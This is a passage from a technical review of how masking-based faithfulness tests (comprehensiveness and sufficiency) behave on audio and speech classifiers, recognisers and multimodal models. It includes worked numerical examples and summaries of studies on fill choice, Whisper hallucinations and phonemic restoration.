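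García-Peguinho and colleagues argue that no fill is neutral, defining a neutral response as a probability of 0.5 for every label. This seems too strict, because most of the 527 sounds are absent from any given clip. Without evidence, a good classifier should give each label a probability close to how often it occurs. "Music" is one of the most common labels in AudioSet, so its probability of 0.19 may mostly reflect that frequency. The 0.69 for "Mains hum" is harder to explain this way, since few recordings contain it.

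### How partial masking moves the output

Most altered recordings in a deletion test still contain some of the original sound. To study these, García-Peguinho and colleagues treated each output as a point with one coordinate per label. Each coordinate was the label's logit, which is ln(q / (1 − q)) for a probability q. They then drew a line from the point for the fully masked clip to the point for the original. If each restored piece of sound just added its share of the evidence, the output would move along this line and be about halfway when half the clip was restored.

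An invented example with two labels shows how they measured departures from the line:

| Clip | Logit for "Dog" | Logit for "White noise" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully masked with noise | −2 | 1 |
| Half masked | 1 | 1 |
| Original | 2 | −2 |

From the fully masked clip to the original, "Dog" rises by 4 and "White noise" falls by 3, so the line is 5 units long. From the fully masked clip to the half-masked one, "Dog" rises by 3 and "White noise" stays the same, a movement of 3 units. The fraction of the line that this covers is:

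τ = (3 × 4 + 0 × (−3)) / 5² = 0.48

The output has therefore moved 0.48 × 5 = 2.4 units along the line and √(3² − 2.4²) = 1.8 units away from it, which is 60% of the total movement of 3 units. An explanation based only on "Dog" captures three quarters of the full rise and misses the unchanged response to the noise.

In the real experiment, the average share away from the line was 41% to 53% for AST and 67% to 77% for the two PANNs models, depending on the fill. A large share away from the line can still leave a large share along it, because the two distances are the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle and their shares don't add up to 100%. In the example, 60% of the movement is away from the line and 80% is along it. When 77% is away from the line, about 64% is along it.

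Some of this movement would probably occur with any fill. If a clip contains a dog followed by music, masking the dog should move the output towards "Music", which may be far from the line. However, the main direction of the movement was often much the same whatever proportion of the clip remained, which is evidence that the fill also contributes. For PANNs without SpecAugment, masked with zeros, the average similarity between these directions was 0.95, where 1 means identical. García-Peguinho and colleagues found that the pattern was specific to each combination of model and fill.

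The correct label's logit didn't always follow the amount of original sound either. When AST received a clip with only 2.5% of the original sound and noise everywhere else, this logit was already about halfway between its fully masked and original values. When more than 75% of the original sound remained, the logit was higher than for the unmasked clip, so the comprehensiveness score would have been negative.

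For a speech classifier with a softmax output, the fill can affect the score even more directly, because the label probabilities add up to 1. If such a classifier has only two labels, with logits of 2 for "bedroom" and 0 for "kitchen", the probability of "bedroom" is 0.88. If the fill raises the logit for "kitchen" to 2, that probability falls to 0.50. Comprehensiveness is then 0.38, even though the logit for "bedroom" hasn't changed. The AudioSet classifiers score their labels independently, so this study couldn't measure that effect.

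### Training with masked input

The two PANNs models give a fairly direct test of whether training with masks makes masking safe. When the fill was zeros, training with SpecAugment roughly halved the variation within each clip in the output's distance from the line, from 14.6 to 7.5, and greatly reduced the distance itself when little of the clip remained. It made little difference when the fill was the average spectrum or noise, so the benefit of training with one fill doesn't seem to carry over to others.

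Even zeros didn't become neutral, since the output still moved well away from the line when clips were about half masked, as most were in the experiment. The main direction of that movement also became less consistent (similarity fell from 0.95 to 0.71), which would make the movement harder to correct for. AST had the smallest share of movement away from the line, but the study didn't test a version of AST without SpecAugment, so the difference could come from its architecture.

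Training with masks can also teach a model to fill in gaps, as it did with wav2vec 2.0. *Is Self-Supervised Learning Enough to Fill in the Gap?* (2024) similarly describes HuBERT, another model pre-trained on masked speech, as "implicitly an inpainting encoder".

Speech recognisers can learn to fill in whole words that are missing from a recording. *Looking Enhances Listening* (2020) replaced words in both the training and test recordings with silence or white noise, using forced alignment to locate them. The recognisers could also use an image related to the speech. They learned to treat silence as a sign that a word was missing and to supply that word.

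*Multimodal Speech Recognition with Unstructured Audio Masking* (2020) reports that, with 20% masking, one recogniser recovered 40.6% of the masked words when it had the right image and 29.3% when it had the wrong one. It therefore often wrote the correct word without that word's audio, even when the image was misleading. If a deletion test only checked whether the word was still in the transcript, the word's sound would seem not to matter.

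Testers can still reasonably use the replacement sound from the model's training, as Fucci and colleagues did, but a low score can then mean that the model inferred the missing word.

### Silence and noise in multimodal models

In some newer models, changing the replacement sound can reverse the apparent effect of removing sound. In *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026) studied nine models that describe videos using both picture and soundtrack. They kept each model's description fixed, replaced the entire soundtrack with silence and measured the change in the logits of words about sound events. They analysed words for the source of a sound, such as "baby", separately from words for the sound itself, such as "crying". For two versions of MiniCPM-o, they repeated the test with quiet white noise.

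In this table, a positive number means the average logit fell after the replacement, as expected if the soundtrack had supported the word.

| Model and type of word | Silence | White noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, source of the sound | −1.20 | +2.15 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, the sound itself | −2.98 | −3.54 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6, source of the sound | −0.32 | −0.57 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6, the sound itself | −0.59 | −0.15 |

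The sign changes in the first row, but the 95% confidence interval for −1.20 runs from −2.78 to 0.19, so silence may have had no effect on those words. There is stronger evidence of a rise for words about the sound itself, where the interval under silence runs from −5.71 to −0.37. In the other seven models, replacing the soundtrack with silence lowered the average logits, apart from one result close to zero.

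A higher logit also doesn't necessarily mean a higher probability, because raising every word's logit by the same amount leaves all the probabilities unchanged. When Cascone and colleagues replaced the picture as well as the soundtrack for MiniCPM-o 4.5, the median logit of the words rose from 106.75 to 129.38. This looks more like a general shift than stronger support for the right words, so these results may not apply to comprehensiveness, which uses probabilities. The experiment also concerned sound events in videos and replaced whole soundtracks rather than single spoken words.

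By contrast, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *OmniTrace* that two audio fills gave similar results. They used questions about short clips from a benchmark of speech, music and other sounds, and ranked one-second units of each clip by attention weight. They then masked the top-ranked units, up to 20% of the clip, and measured the fall in the average log-probability per token of the model's answer. From this they subtracted the fall caused by masking the same number of randomly chosen units.

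With silence at the level of the clip's background noise, the difference was 0.069 for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and 0.143 for MiniCPM-o 4.5. Replacing the vectors for those units with their mean instead gave differences of 0.078 and 0.138, respectively.

The subtraction probably helps explain why the two fills gave similar results. If a fill does the same damage wherever it is inserted, that damage also occurs with the random units and cancels out. The result therefore shows that the comparison with random units hardly depended on which fill Yan and colleagues used, but not that either fill is neutral. Cascone and colleagues replaced the whole soundtrack, so they had no such control.

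On text, hiding one random passage with the mean-vector fill lowered the log-probability by 1.70 per token, compared with 0.03 for blank tokens. The average token therefore kept only 18% of its original probability with the mean vector, but 97% with blanks. Yan and colleagues concluded that a test using the mean vector would mostly measure the damage done by the replacement, so they didn't use this fill for text.

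### Invented speech in silence

The replacement sound can make a speech recogniser add words to the transcript as well as remove them. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025), Whisper large-v3 produced words or numbers for 40.3% of 301,317 files without speech. About 35% of these invented transcripts were "thank you" or "thanks for watching". The correct transcript for such files is empty, so any text counts as an error, as *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) points out.

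Room tone doesn't prevent the problem. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested Whisper large-v3 on 42 clips of room tone at six noise levels and seven lengths, and the model wrote words for 26 of them (61.9%). It also wrote words for 97.0% of music clips and 89.9% of clips of other sounds. Barański and colleagues found much lower rates with the language set to English and mostly default settings otherwise. Zolkepli let the model choose the language, which may explain part of the difference.

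A second experiment by Barański and colleagues is closer to a deletion test, which leaves some speech in the recording. They took 80 recordings, averaging 10 seconds, that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added silence or other sounds before the speech, after it, or both. Whisper invented or repeated text in 17.1% of transcripts with added silence and 21.1% with other sounds. The type of error differed more than the rate. With silence, 67.5% of the faulty transcripts contained a stock phrase and 34.1% contained repetition, compared with 21.6% and 80.3% with other sounds.

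Adding one second of sound caused errors in only 0.3% of transcripts, compared with 11.9% for 10 seconds and 44.5% for 30 seconds. Part of the increase is probably because longer files exceed Whisper's 30-second window. Given the low rate for one-second additions, masking a single word may rarely produce invented text, although this experiment added sound at the ends of the speech, not in the middle. The risk is greater when measuring sufficiency, because keeping only the top-ranked word of a long recording leaves many seconds of fill.

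A recogniser that rarely outputs words during silence can also miss real speech, so it isn't necessarily safer to test. Zolkepli examined a Malay version of Whisper trained on non-speech audio. It output words for only 16.7% of the room-tone clips, but it also recovered just 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for the original model. If a tester keeps one word and masks the rest, such a model may output nothing even when the word is clear.

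Zolkepli largely avoided this trade-off by adding synthetic recordings of the commonly invented phrases to the training data, so that the model had to tell real speech from silence. The best version wrote words for only one of the room-tone clips (2.4%) and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases.

Models that describe audio in free text can make the same mistake. In *MECAT*, Niu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that many of them invented speech, such as "I'm gonna be a daddy", when given silent clips. Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-Omni-Flash identified the silence. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often each model makes the error.

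### Phonemic restoration

People also fill in missing speech, an effect called phonemic restoration, and they do it more readily when noise covers the gap. The psychologist Richard Warren replaced the first "s" of "legislatures" in a recorded sentence with a cough. Listeners couldn't tell exactly where the cough was and reported that all the speech sounds were present, according to *Missing phonemes are perceptually restored but differently by native and non-native listeners*. When Warren left the gap silent, they could locate it accurately, according to *Phonemic restoration in Alzheimer's disease and semantic dementia*.

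Noise can also make interrupted speech easier to understand. *Effects of Stimulus Complexity on the Phonemic Restoration Effect* found this with all five sets of recordings it tested. The benefit was larger when the words could be almost anything than when they came from a small fixed set, as voice commands often do. *Phonemic restoration of interrupted locally time-reversed speech* describes an earlier experiment in which noise in 333-millisecond gaps, about the length of a word, improved sentence intelligibility by 15%. In another experiment, noise didn't help with lists of unrelated words, which suggests listeners need context to fill the gaps.

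*Perceptual Learning of Interrupted Speech* discusses two explanations. Noise could be covering speech that continued underneath it, and it also hides the abrupt edges of a gap. The second could apply to speech models too, since an abrupt edge can look like a consonant in a spectrogram.

The speech recognisers in *Multimodal Speech Recognition with Unstructured Audio Masking* recovered fewer masked words under white noise than under silence. They had trained on the same fill they faced in the test, so unfamiliar noise can't explain the difference. Silence may have been a clearer signal that a word was missing. Human listeners fill in a missing word more often when noise replaces it. If a speech model did the same, masking a word with noise would tend to give it a lower importance score than masking it with silence.

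Evidence from the models in this report is more limited. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026) cites an experiment that used noise-filled and silent gaps and found phonemic restoration in both models. The paper's own tests concern African American English, in which speakers may drop the last consonant of a word ending in "nt" or "nd". Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal vectors could tell the two endings apart with a peak accuracy of about 93% to 96%. This suggests that the models represent consonants the speaker left out, though some of the information could come from clues in the remaining vowel and "n".

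Restoration research also offers a useful control for deletion tests. In later experiments, Samuel compared words in which white noise replaced a phoneme with words in which the noise was added to it. A tester could do the same with "bedroom", using noise quiet enough to leave the word intelligible. Suppose the original probability is 0.90, adding the noise lowers it to 0.70, and replacing the word with the same noise lowers it to 0.30. Ordinary masking would give the word a score of 0.60, but the noise itself causes at least some of the 0.20 drop seen when it is only added. Subtracting that 0.20 leaves 0.40, a better estimate of the effect of losing the word, though it may be slightly low because even quiet noise hides some of the speech. Silence has no equivalent control because adding zeros to a recording changes nothing.

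## Calculating comprehensiveness and sufficiency on spoken words

Pastor and colleagues adapted comprehensiveness and sufficiency to speech by treating the audio of each word like a text token. They located words with WhisperX and masked them with zeros. They scored each word using leave-one-out or LIME, then masked more and more of the top-ranked words and averaged the results.

The free Python library *ferret* can calculate comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022) introduced it for text classifiers, and it now handles speech too. In the documentation for ferret's *Speech XAI*, one command explains a recording by leave-one-out and two more compute comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Users can therefore get both numbers without choosing how many words to remove at each step or how to handle negative scores, although these choices can change the result a great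 deal.

### Leave-one-out scores for one command

Pastor and colleagues give leave-one-out scores for the recording of "Turn up the bedroom heat" that Gatto later divided into phonemes:

| Label | Turn | up | the | bedroom | heat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| increase | 0.250 | 0.545 | 0.260 | 0.139 | 0.021 |
| heat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.550 |
| bedroom | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.087 | 0.997 | 0.323 |

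All 15 scores come from the same six runs, because every run gives probabilities for the action, the object and the location. For "increase", the ranking is "up", "the", "Turn", "bedroom", "heat". "The" comes second, which is a little surprising. Its lead over "Turn" is only 0.010, so a small shift in the word boundaries might reverse their order.

For LIME, Pastor and colleagues ran the model on 1,000 randomly masked copies of each recording and fitted a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. A five-word recording has only 32 combinations of masked and unmasked words, so here too running each one once would take less compute. Those 32 outputs are also enough to compute both faithfulness scores for any ranking of the five words.

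### A worked calculation

To continue from the leave-one-out scores for "increase", we need the model's output with several words masked at once. We invented the probabilities below, including 0.95 for the original recording, except for two that follow from that value and the published scores.

| Top-ranked words | Probability with these masked | Fall | Probability with only these kept | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
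| up | 0.405 | 0.545 | 0.600 | 0.350 |
| up, the | 0.300 | 0.650 | 0.620 | 0.330 |
| up, the, Turn | 0.150 | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.050 |
| up, the, Turn, bedroom | 0.120 | 0.830 | 0.929 | 0.021 |
| all five | 0.100 | 0.850 | 0.950 | 0 |

The fall of 0.545 in the first row is the leave-one-out score of "up". The fall of 0.021 in the fourth row is the score of "heat", because keeping the other four words is the same as masking that one. Kept words stay at their original times, and zeros replace the masked words.

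Averaging each column of falls gives a comprehensiveness of 0.735 and a sufficiency of 0.150. These averages follow ferret's code for text, which has no term for removing no words. The formula from DeYoung and colleagues includes that term, which is zero, so comprehensiveness drops to 3.675 / 6 = 0.61. Applying the same formula to sufficiency adds a term for keeping no words. This leaves a probability of 0.10, a fall of 0.85, so sufficiency rises to 1.601 / 6 = 0.27.

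Reversing the ranking puts "heat" first and "up" last. We need no new probabilities, because masking "heat" and "bedroom" is the same as keeping the other three words. The falls in probability are 0.021, 0.050, 0.330, 0.350 and 0.850, which average 0.320. Even a good ranking reversed gets a fairly high comprehensiveness, and more than half of it comes from the last step, where every word is masked and the order no longer matters.

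### Results on three datasets

Pastor and colleagues tested 3,793 recordings from Fluent Speech Commands, 1,441 from ITALIC and 942 from IEMOCAP. ITALIC contains Italian commands with 60 possible intents, and IEMOCAP contains emotional conversations between actors, with five labels in this experiment. They used wav2vec 2.0 for the two English datasets and XLS-R, a multilingual model from the same family, for ITALIC. They also scored changes in pitch, speed, reverberation and noise, but tested faithfulness only for words.

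For comparison, a random explainer gave each word a score between −1 and 1. Its figures are averages over five rounds.

| Label | Comprehensiveness: leave-one-out | LIME | Random | Sufficiency: leave-one-out | LIME | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action (Fluent) | 0.623 | 0.638 | 0.299 | 0.161 | 0.165 | 0.483 |
| Object (Fluent) | 0.627 | 0.663 | 0.251 | 0.086 | 0.077 | 0.447 |
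| Location (Fluent) | 0.467 | 0.481 | 0.192 | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.338 |
| Intent (ITALIC) | 0.693 | 0.723 | 0.325 | 0.158 | 0.139 | 0.558 |
| Emotion (IEMOCAP) | 0.507 | 0.484 | 0.274 | 0.310 | 0.264 | 0.454 |

Both methods clearly beat random scores on every label. LIME did better than leave-one-out in eight of the ten comparisons, perhaps because it masks several words at once, as the test does. Pastor and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations and tests are closely related.

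LIME scored worse than leave-one-out in two cases. The gap in sufficiency for the action label is only 0.004. Pastor and colleagues reported a sufficiency of 0.158 for leave-one-out on that label in a 2023 preprint of the same paper, and the score changed by 0.003 between versions even though leave-one-out involves no random sampling, so I would read nothing into a gap of that size. The gap in comprehensiveness for emotion is 0.023, but LIME had better sufficiency on that label, so neither method is more faithful for emotion overall.

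Comprehensiveness for location may be low because many commands in Fluent Speech Commands mention no location, so their correct label is "none". Four of the five commands that Shen prints from the dataset mention no location. Masking words in "Switch the lights on" adds little evidence that the speaker named a room, so the probability of "none" may hardly fall whichever words the test masks. Scoring these recordings separately would show how much they lower the average.

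In a separate study of plausibility, all 35 participants preferred the LIME explanations to random ones. They rated LIME's explanations at 3.13 out of 4 for Fluent Speech Commands and 3.37 for ITALIC.

### Why random rankings score so high

Suppose a classifier's prediction depends entirely on one word of a five-word command. The probability of the predicted class is 0.90 with the word and 0.10 without it. A perfect ranking masks that word first, so comprehensiveness, averaged over the five steps, is 0.80. A random ranking has a one in five chance of having masked the word after the first step, two in five after the second, and so on until all five words are masked. Its expected comprehensiveness is 0.80 × (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 1) / 5 = 0.48, which is 60% of the best possible score.

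For the action label, Attanasio and colleagues report a random comprehensiveness of 0.299 and a random sufficiency of 0.483. These differ from the expected values of 0.48 and 0.32 in our example, probably because their software discards words with negative scores before masking. About half of the random explainer's scores are negative, so it usually masks only two or three of the five words. With this rule, the expected comprehensiveness in our example falls to 0.28 and the expected sufficiency rises to 0.53.

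The published random scores are further evidence that the study used this rule. If a random order included all five words, comprehensiveness would average over masking one to five words, and sufficiency over masking four words down to none. Random comprehensiveness would then have to be higher than random sufficiency, but in the published results it is lower for all five labels. Silencing the pauses during the sufficiency test could also raise the sufficiency score, but discarding negative scores explains both the direction and the approximate size of the difference.

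The random score also depends on the model and the recording:

| Invented classifier | Best ranking | Random scores, negatives discarded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needs one word out of three | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Needs one word out of five | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Needs one word out of ten | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Needs two particular words out of five | 0.80 | 0.47 |

In the last row, masking either of the two words lowers the probability to 0.10, so random masking does so more often. None of these differences depends on the quality of an explanation. A raw comprehensiveness of 0.50 would be well above chance for the first three classifiers and barely above it for the fourth.

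This is why the gap between an explanation's score and the random baseline is more informative than the raw score. In Pastor and colleagues' results, leave-one-out has a higher comprehensiveness for emotion (0.507) than for location (0.467), but its gap over the random baseline is smaller for emotion (0.233) than for location (0.275).

An explanation can have a high raw comprehensiveness score even when randomly chosen tokens score about as high. *ICE* (2026) evaluates explanations of written reasoning by comparing them with random tokens. Across 120 combinations of model, task and metric, this comparison and the raw comprehensiveness score, with a pass mark of 0.5, led to different conclusions in 44% of cases. In 92% of these disagreements, the explanation passed on its raw score but not on the comparison. Most of those raw scores were between 0.65 and 0.99.

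### A fairer random baseline

The gaps in Pastor and colleagues' results may still be too large, because the random explainer tends to mask fewer words than the real one. All five leave-one-out scores for "increase" are positive, so the test masks up to five words, whereas with random scores it stops after two or three on average. In the example with one important word out of five, the best ranking beats random scores by 0.52 when the software discards negative scores, but it beats a random order of all five words by only 0.32. The other 0.20 comes from masking more words.

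Shuffling the explanation's own scores among the words avoids this. The shuffled version has as many positive scores as the original, so the test masks the same number of words for both.

For short commands, a tester can score every possible ranking of the words instead of sampling random ones. Five words have 120 possible orders, and running the model on the 32 masked versions of the recording gives the output for every step of every order. The tester can then report how many of the 120 scores the explanation beats. This count describes a single recording, whereas the published margins on the random scores (0.002 to 0.007) are standard deviations over five repetitions of a whole-dataset average. Those margins would be small even if the scores varied widely between recordings.

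### Percentage steps on a five-word command

On five words, DeYoung and colleagues' steps of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% round up to one, one, one, one and three words, so four of the five steps repeat the same measurement. Rounding down gives none, none, none, one and two. The ranking for "increase" then gets very different scores from the same invented probabilities:

| Removal steps | Comprehensiveness |
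| --- | --- |
| One word at a time | 0.735 |
| 10% to 100%, rounded down, repeats counted | 0.65 |
| 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50%, rounded up, with the zero term | 0.50 |
| 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50%, rounded down, with the zero term | 0.20 |

Attanasio and colleagues used steps of 10% from 10% to 100%. On a five-word command, rounding up to whole words would count every set of words twice, and rounding down would include an empty set. The code for text in ferret skips a step if it selects the same tokens as the previous step. If the empty set is also left out, five words give five steps whether the program rounds up or down.

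On recordings of more than ten words, 10% steps begin to remove several words at once. With 20 words, the first step removes two, so the score can't show whether the explanation ranked the most important word first or second. Most spoken commands are short enough to remove one word at a time, which also makes the steps easy to describe. On longer recordings, a tester could remove single words up to a fixed number, such as five, and use the same number for every explanation.

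### Removing by word count or by duration

Unlike text tokens, spoken words have durations, so masking "newspaper" removes far more sound than masking "the". Another command in the dataset, "Fetch the newspaper", has the label "bring". In Pastor and colleagues' results for the whole test set, "newspaper" was one of the most influential words for this label, presumably because people in this dataset who ask for a newspaper want someone to bring it.

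In an invented example, "Fetch" lasts 0.3 seconds, "the" 0.1 and "newspaper" 0.6, with no pauses. Masking "newspaper" lowers the probability by 0.50, masking "Fetch" lowers it by 0.40, masking both lowers it by 0.85, and masking everything lowers it by 0.90. One explanation ranks "newspaper" first, "Fetch" second and "the" last, and another swaps the first two.

If we remove one word at a time, the explanation with "newspaper" first scores (0.50 + 0.85 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.75, and the one with "Fetch" first scores (0.40 + 0.85 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.72.

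Now let the test remove up to 10% of the sound, then up to 20% and so on, masking a word only when all of it fits within the limit:

| Share of sound that may be removed | Fall with "newspaper" first | Fall with "Fetch" first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% and 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 30%, 40% and 50% | 0 | 0.40 |
| 60%, 70% and 80% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average over the ten steps | 0.325 | 0.415 |

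The explanation that ranks "Fetch" first now scores better. "Fetch" also moves above "newspaper" if we divide each word's score by its duration, since masking "Fetch" lowers the probability by 1.33 per second of audio and masking "newspaper" lowers it by 0.83.

Both results are valid. Counting words suits a claim about which word the model depends on most, and counting duration suits a claim about where the evidence is most concentrated. Duration is better for comparing explanations that use different units, because otherwise the explanation with longer units removes more sound at every step. When the test counts words, also reporting the average duration removed at each step helps show whether a method scores well mainly by choosing long words.

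When all windows are the same length, a given fraction of the windows is also the same fraction of the duration. *TRACE* used 20 windows of 500 milliseconds for 10-second clips, after a small trial of 10, 20 and 50 windows. Windows of that length would divide a two-second command into only four pieces, most of them containing parts of several words.

Sufficiency can also be based on duration. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (2026) cuts each audio clip into N equal pieces and has models answer questions about the clip from one piece at a time. The retention rate is the average accuracy on single pieces divided by the accuracy on full clips. For example, if a model answers 80% of questions correctly from full clips and 60% from single quarters, its retention rate is 0.75. This measure doesn't rank the pieces, so it works like a random baseline for sufficiency. If the rate is close to 1, almost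 any piece is enough, and a good sufficiency score is little evidence that an explanation chose its piece well.

### Negative scores and ties

Pastor and colleagues give an example from IEMOCAP in which the sentence "It's really romantic" is spoken with a laugh and labelled "happy". LIME scored "It's" at −0.02, "really" at 0.24 and "romantic" at 0.04. If the software discards negative scores, the test masks "really" and then "romantic", but never "It's".

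They are discarded because a rationale should contain only the words that support the prediction. However, this makes the result depend on the sign of very small scores. Suppose an explanation of "increase" ranked the words as before but gave "bedroom" and "heat" scores of −0.001. The test would stop after three words. Comprehensiveness would fall from 0.735 to 0.665, and sufficiency would worsen from 0.150 to 0.243.

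If every score is negative, no words remain to test, so the ferret code assigns a comprehensiveness of 0 and a sufficiency of 1 without measuring either. This appears to have happened in an example that Attanasio and colleagues published, in which a text classifier gave "Great movie for a great nap!" a 0.922 probability of being positive. One gradient method gave all seven tokens negative scores, and its published results are 0.00 for comprehensiveness and 1.00 for sufficiency. A measured sufficiency couldn't be 1.00, because a probability of 0.922 can't fall by more than 0.922. This method's ranking also agreed best with leave-one-out among the six methods in the example.

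A tester can avoid this by ranking all words from highest to lowest score, whatever their signs, and masking the same number for every method. Negative scores are worth reporting separately because they may reveal, for example, a word that pulls the model towards the wrong label. *TRACE* reports average and positive attributions in its main results and negative attributions in a supplementary analysis.

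Ties are common when the model is very confident. For the label "heat", the words "Turn", "up" and "the" all score zero to three decimal places. If the software treats zero as positive, it has to rank these words, and sorting programs often leave tied words in sentence order. This arbitrarily biases the test toward early or late words. Averaging the result over the six possible orders of these words removes the bias. Masking all three in one step also removes it, but changes the number of steps in the average.

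If the software discards zeros instead, the test has only two steps. Suppose masking "heat" lowers the probability by the published 0.550, and masking "bedroom" as well lowers it by a total of 0.60. Comprehensiveness is then 0.575. If the software keeps the zeros and the total falls at the next three steps are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, comprehensiveness is 0.71.

### Pauses in the sufficiency test

For text, the sufficiency test keeps only the top-ranked words and removes everything else. A recording also contains pauses and background sound before and after the speech, which the formula for text doesn't cover. The tester can leave these in, since they have no scores in the explanation, or silence them along with the unselected words.

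If the pauses stay, keeping all the words reproduces the original recording and the last fall is zero, as in the worked calculation. If the tester silences the pauses, the last fall can be larger. Suppose the model's probability for "increase" drops from 0.95 to 0.89 when all five words remain but the sound between and around them is silenced. If silencing the pauses lowers the probability by the same 0.06 at every step, sufficiency worsens from 0.150 to 0.210 even though the explanation hasn't changed. A tester could detect this by running the model once on all the words without the pauses, and could then measure the falls from 0.89 instead of 0.95.

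Leaving the pauses in causes a different problem. If zeros replace the unselected words and the gaps keep their room noise, the recording still shows how many words there were and how long each one lasted. This can be enough to recognise some properties of speech. In *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026), a classifier that received only word durations, phones (individual speech sounds) and pauses detected whether a word was emphasised with 83.2% accuracy, as well as the best text model. With three levels of emphasis, its accuracy was 65.0%, compared with about 84% for models that received the audio. Masking hides the phones, so the test recording contains less information than this classifier had. Still, for emotion or dementia detection, a good sufficiency score with the pauses left in may partly reflect the rhythm of the unselected words.

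For commands, leaving the pauses in is reasonable because it changes less of the recording. When the pauses have their own scores, the sufficiency test can keep or silence them by rank.

### Probability or log-odds

The code for text in ferret measures falls in the softmax probability. Both scores therefore stay between −1 and 1 and are easy to read, but equal changes in probability can correspond to very different changes in the evidence for a label. The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), show this better near 0 and 1:

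| Change in probability | Fall in probability | Fall in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9999 to 0.9996 | 0.0003 | 1.39 |
| 0.99 to 0.90 | 0.09 | 2.40 |
| 0.60 to 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.61 |

The change in the first row would appear as a score of 0.000, even though the combined probability of all the other labels quadruples. Some of the zeros for the label "heat" could come from similar changes.

Within one recording, switching from probability to log-odds can't change a leave-one-out ranking, because a lower probability always means lower log-odds. It can change a LIME ranking, since the linear model then fits different numbers. It can also change which explanation has the better average over several steps or recordings. In the table, the fall from 0.60 to 0.45 is the largest in probability and the smallest in log-odds.

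Log-odds have no upper limit, so a few recordings can dominate an average. A fall in probability from 0.9999 to 0.0001 is a drop of 18.4 in log-odds, nearly eight times as much as the fall from 0.99 to 0.90. Reporting the median, or limiting probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999 before converting them, reduces this effect.

*TRACE* replaces probabilities with a margin in favour of the model's chosen answer, which suits its yes-or-no questions. For a classifier with many labels, a similar margin could compare the predicted label with the second most probable label for the original recording. The tester would have to keep comparing the same two labels, because a different label may rank second once words are removed.

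## Scoring explanations when the output is a transcript, a translation or a reply

Transcripts, translations and free-text answers have no single predicted class whose probability a tester could compare before and after masking. Testers mostly use one of four substitutes:

- **Word survival.** Run the recogniser on the masked recording, line up the new transcript with the original one and check whether a given word is still there.
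- **Sentence similarity.** Convert both transcripts into vectors with a language model and measure how close they are, with 1 for identical meaning.
- **Word error rate (WER).** Count the substituted, missing and extra words in the new transcript and divide by the length of the original.
- **Fixed-token log-probability.** Feed the original transcript to the decoder token by token, whatever it would have written itself, and record how probable each token is with and without the mask.

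These measures can disagree. In this invented example, a recogniser transcribes "Turn the bedroom heat down" correctly, and a tester then masks one word at a time:

| Word masked | New transcript | Word survives | WER | Similarity | Fall in the word's log-probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turn | In the bedroom he sat down | No | 60% | 0.45 | 1.50 (0.90 to 0.20) |
| the | Turn the bedroom heat down | Yes | 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 (0.99 to 0.60) |
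| bedroom | Turn the heat down | No | 20% | 0.85 | 4.55 (0.95 to 0.01) |
| down | Turn the bedroom heat up | No | 20% | 0.93 | 1.15 (0.95 to 0.30) |

"Turn" ranks first by WER and similarity, and "bedroom" ranks first by log-probability. Similarity hardly changes when "down" becomes "up", though this is probably the worst mistake for the person in the bedroom. Only the log-probability changes when "the" is masked.

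For WER and word survival, the original transcript should be the recogniser's own output, including its mistakes. If the tester uses a human transcript instead, masking a word that the recogniser already got wrong may not change the score.

### Falls in log-probability for single words

Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, tested the fixed-token measure on six recognisers and speech language models. They replaced 8,927 words and short phrases with silence, using MFA's boundaries. For a word with K tokens, the score is:

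(1/K) × Σ [log p(token | earlier tokens, original sound) − log p(token | earlier tokens, masked sound)]

A fall of ln 2, about 0.69, means a one-token word is half as probable without its sound. The fall was no larger than this for 33% to 49% of correctly recognised single words, depending on the model. "The" in the example would be one of them. Some of these words may have left traces in the neighbouring sound, but this is unlikely to explain such a large share.

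Sailor and colleagues also let the models transcribe the masked recordings freely. Among correctly recognised words and phrases, the fifth with the smallest falls still appeared in the transcript 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the speech collection, compared with about 1% for the fifth with the largest falls. The fixed-token score therefore predicts well whether a word will still be transcribed after masking.

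### Early explanations of whole transcripts

An older approach reduces each transcript to a yes-or-no label so that methods for classifiers apply. Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Explanations for Automatic Speech Recognition*, used two versions of this label. The first counted a transcript as unchanged if its WER against the original was zero, and the second if its sentence similarity was above 0.5. In the example, masking "bedroom" changes the transcript under the first rule but not the second.

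They adapted three methods from image classification: statistical fault localisation, Causal and LIME. All three silence random sets of 32-millisecond frames. Statistical fault localisation was developed in software testing to find faulty lines of code. For each frame, it counts how often the transcript changed when the frame was silent and when it was present, then ranks the frames by these counts. Causal gives a stretch of sound a score of 1 / (1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other stretches that must be silent before silencing this one changes the output. For the two halves of the volume command, k is 1, so each half scores 0.5, whereas leave-one-out gives both zero.

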